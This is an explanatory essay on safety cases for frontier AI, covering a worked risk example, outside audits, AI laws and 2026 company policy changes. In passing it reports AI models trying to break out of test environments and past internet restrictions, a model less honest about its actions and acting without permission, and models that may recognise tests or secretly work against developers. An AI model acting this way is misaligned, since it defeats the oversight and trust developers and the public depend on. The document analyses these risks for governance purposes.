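Once there is a limit on risk, a developer has to show that its model stays within it. Other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British offshore oil companies have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988 and 167 people died. In a safety case, the operator has to explain why its fire pumps would be enough, not just show an inspector with a checklist that none is missing, and the regulator can reject the explanation.

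### The parts of a safety case

The claim is a statement of what is safe, for which use and to what standard. The evidence is what the developer has measured or observed, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. The assumptions are what the developer takes to be true without testing.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as applying to a system in "a given context". A case for a chatbot that helps office workers therefore doesn't cover the same model running unattended on a company's servers. A safety case also needs a risk limit set outside the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a developer can't complete its case until someone has decided how much risk is unacceptable.

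Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It is capable of causing one, but the safeguards around it would prevent that.
- It could cause one despite the safeguards, but it can be trusted not to.
- The model is too advanced for people to judge, but AI advisers with a good record consider it safe.

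The first kind is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer use it as their models improve. Once a model can break into well-protected computers, its developer needs evidence about safeguards or behaviour instead, which is harder to get. The fourth kind would still require someone to make a safety case for the advisers.

### A short example and its weak points

Suppose a regulator allows a 5% yearly chance that criminals will use a particular model for an attack that does more than $500 million of damage. A developer wants to release a model that can hack, with a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Its safety case might look like this:

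| Part | What the developer writes | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With the filter on, the yearly chance of such an attack is below 5% | What about harm the model does without a criminal's help? |
| Evidence | 300 skilled testers each spent a week trying to get past the filter, and none succeeded | Would a criminal give up after a week? |
| Argument | At most 1% of criminal groups will get past the filter, and one in ten of those will do $500 million of damage, so 50 groups create a 4.9% chance | Are the 50 attempts independent? |
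| Assumptions | No more than 50 groups will try, the figure of one in ten is right, and nobody will steal the model's weights | Who made these estimates, and how wrong could they be? |

The 1% comes from the 3/n rule, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3/300 for 300 testers. Each group then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major attack.

The most damaging question is whether the groups succeed or fail independently. If each group has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 will. If that group posts its method online and the other 49 copy it before the developer reacts, a major attack is almost certain. The yearly chance of a major attack is then about 39%, nearly eight times the limit. To answer this question, the developer would have to show how quickly it detects and blocks a new method, but the safety case contains no evidence of that.

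A reviewer would also ask for the testers' original records, because the claim passes narrowly. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the upper bound would be 1.6% instead of 1%, and the yearly chance would be 7.6%. A developer could therefore turn a fail into a pass by classifying one doubtful result as a failed attempt. The developer can fairly reply that 1% is an upper bound and that the true rate is probably lower. But if the burden of proof is on the developer, as it was on the mine owner in *Edwards*, the regulator should use the 1%.

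Finally, the claim covers only misuse by criminals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) considers two ways the company's hacking-capable model could cause harm: attackers could misuse it, or the model itself could take unauthorised actions. The developer in the example would need a second argument to cover unauthorised actions by the model.

### What an outside auditor checks

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, had missed the danger. The people who prepared the case had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the work as paperwork.

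An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it describes, whether repeating them gives the same results, whether the results support the claim, and whether the company left out a way for things to go wrong. These checks require access to the model, the original records and the staff.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developer:

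- Training did not encourage models to do this.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are reasonable, though readers may sometimes have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. thezvi approves of the four assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Even if Apollo confirmed all four claims, OpenAI would need a further argument to connect them to an acceptable level of harm.

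### Safety cases before training continues

Agents can do harm during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, because many of those tasks involve running programs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier training run of this kind continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

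卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail. The company must document how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague from outside the training team then looks for flaws and writes a dissent report, and the team must respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if it discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

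The dissent report is a good answer to the Nimrod problem, but its author works for the company. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in Financial Express, reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. The researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. Whoever is right, an employee asked to write a dissent report may worry about the consequences, while an outsider with a fixed contract would have less to lose.

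According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when employees or customers use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) fills part of this gap by requiring one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi also proposes counting an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. A blocked escape did no damage, but it shows that the model will try to escape, and the next safeguard may not work. Airlines record near misses for the same reason.

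Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is already organised much like a safety case. Its section on models that might act against human wishes rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the list of threats is sufficient. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can therefore dispute the reasoning, but they can't compare the result with a numerical limit because the claims are expressed in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely".

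### Duties and penalties in law

Three laws already in force or about to take effect require the largest developers to document how they manage severe risks:

| Law | Main duties | Level of acceptable risk | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | None | European Commission, since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
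| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | None | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | None | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

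California comes closest to defining a limit. Its SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. This sets a severity for a risk threshold but not a probability. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which would have let a court decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

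Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own policy, which is hard to discover from outside. But it can't show that the policy is strict enough unless the auditor has some other limit to compare it with.

The EU can fine a large developer far more than California can. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion in August. At that revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, while California's $1 million is about 13 minutes of revenue. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which may worry a company more than a fine.

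These laws also differ in how they treat unreleased models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's rules mostly apply once a model is on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws, covers its released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight.

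### How company limits held up in 2026

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to delay development that might be dangerous. It replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

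In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports with outside review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports are due every three to six months, and the chief executive, the board and others can veto large advances in capability. But Anthropic can change any of these terms at any time, and thezvi concludes that the policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments.

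OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical, and requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model even while it is still being developed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Before the Hugging Face incident, it had not monitored all training that used tools. It now required such monitoring for its most capable models, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the training being monitored. The large run restarted on 28 August.

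On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. In one test Astra took over a computer through a well-protected web browser. OpenAI announced the same day that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced hacking work.

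OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

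These are large improvements, but a reviewer would still have questions. A model that refuses 91.5% of tricks will answer about one in twelve, so OpenAI's case depends heavily on its other filters. The Hugging Face test resembles an attack OpenAI already knew about, and a model can pass it without being safe in unfamiliar situations. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number. OpenAI also made the decision itself. Under the framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result.

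OpenAI shelved Astra's intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new version was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. So developers can't simply carry over a safety case from one model to the next, even when both are built in much the same way. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. It is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the training pauses, which delayed products OpenAI expected to sell.

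OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions. Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not obviously object, though one day's trading is poor evidence of what a delay costs.

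Both companies slowed down in 2026, Anthropic after dropping its promise to do so. But each decided for itself when to stop and when the conditions for restarting had been met, and outsiders had no agreed limit to check those decisions against.

### Legitimate revision and moving the limit

A limit for a new technology will sometimes be wrong, and a company that could never change its limit would have a reason to make it vague. The US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments on mice gave reassuring results. This revision was legitimate because the evidence concerned the danger itself.

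Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA officials changed what counted as acceptable to match what the shuttle was doing. The rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were not supposed to erode. When hot gas burned a third of the way through one of them on an earlier flight, officials described this as a safety factor of three. A failed seal later destroyed *Challenger*. Richard Feynman objected to the officials' reasoning because any erosion was a sign something was wrong.

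A simple test of a change to the limit is whether the company would have made it if its product had already met the old limit. A change based on new evidence that a capability is less dangerous than experts thought would pass, but one prompted by a launch date or a competitor's release would not. But outsiders can rarely see a company's motives, so they need rules that make it harder to move the limit for the wrong reason.

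The company should publish in advance the kinds of evidence that would justify changing a threshold. If it has said that it will raise a hacking threshold only after outside tests show that defenders are fixing flaws faster, raising it just because a model failed will be awkward. California's SB 53 requires less. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can explain the change after making it.

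Under SB 53, a company can weaken its own policy without anyone's permission. Someone outside the company should have to approve any loosening of the limits. Tightening them needs no approval, because the delay would prolong the danger. An outside body could reject a reasonable change out of excessive caution, but it should at least have to explain its decision.

Fixed review dates prevent a company from timing a change to suit itself. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, which may be too slow. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a yearly review now covers about twice as much progress, and it would make sense to add a review before each major training run.

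Some incidents should trigger a review immediately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI stopped employees from using it, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI itself decided that the failures were serious enough to act on. A written rule requiring a review after specified incidents, such as any attempt by a model to leave its test environment, would remove that discretion.

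A public record of changes makes all these rules easier to enforce. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards by January 2027. The method had to match what outside participants found in its reward programme. Anthropic reported in October that it had succeeded. Readers can compare the reported result with the original goal, although Anthropic judged its own success. The company's August risk report also lists changes to two thresholds near the beginning, where readers are likely to notice them. One threshold covers automating AI research, and the other covers developing new biological and chemical weapons.

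By these standards, Anthropic's February change was partly legitimate. The company announced it and explained why. But a promise to pause matters most when competition makes it hard to keep, and competition was one of the reasons Anthropic dropped it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's first article on the change, argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later agreements with other companies and governments harder to reach. It also credits Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the promise in practice.

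### Acting alone while rivals continue

Anthropic's defence is that a careful company may not make anyone safer by stopping while its rivals continue. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless one adds 3 in 1,000, for a total of 4 in 1,000. If the careful developer stops and its customers move to the careless one, raising that company's contribution by half, the total rises to 4.5 in 1,000. If the increase is only a tenth, the total falls to 3.3 in 1,000. The defence may therefore be correct, but it depends on a prediction about customers and rivals, and the company making that prediction benefits from concluding that it should continue.

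Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, in which case none of them stops. The example leaves out that a pause by one company can make it easier for others to pause or for a government to act. Short delays also set a company back less than the defence implies. Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would be a substantial setback, but one a company could recover from. The defence is most convincing against an indefinite pause by one company and least convincing against a delay of a few weeks to finish a specific piece of safety work.

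Both companies now want rules that bind their rivals too. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it proposed common limits on 30 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The idea came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could monitor their models well enough.

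The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words, so a lower number means a more capable model. A shared measure would make it harder for each company to design a test its own model passes. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

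Amodei wants legislation instead. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that his proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how cautious the company thinks it can be when acting alone. Other developers could publish the same two figures for each of their limits, one for acting alone and one for when the same rule binds their rivals. They could also state what proof of their rivals' compliance they would accept before moving to the stricter figure.
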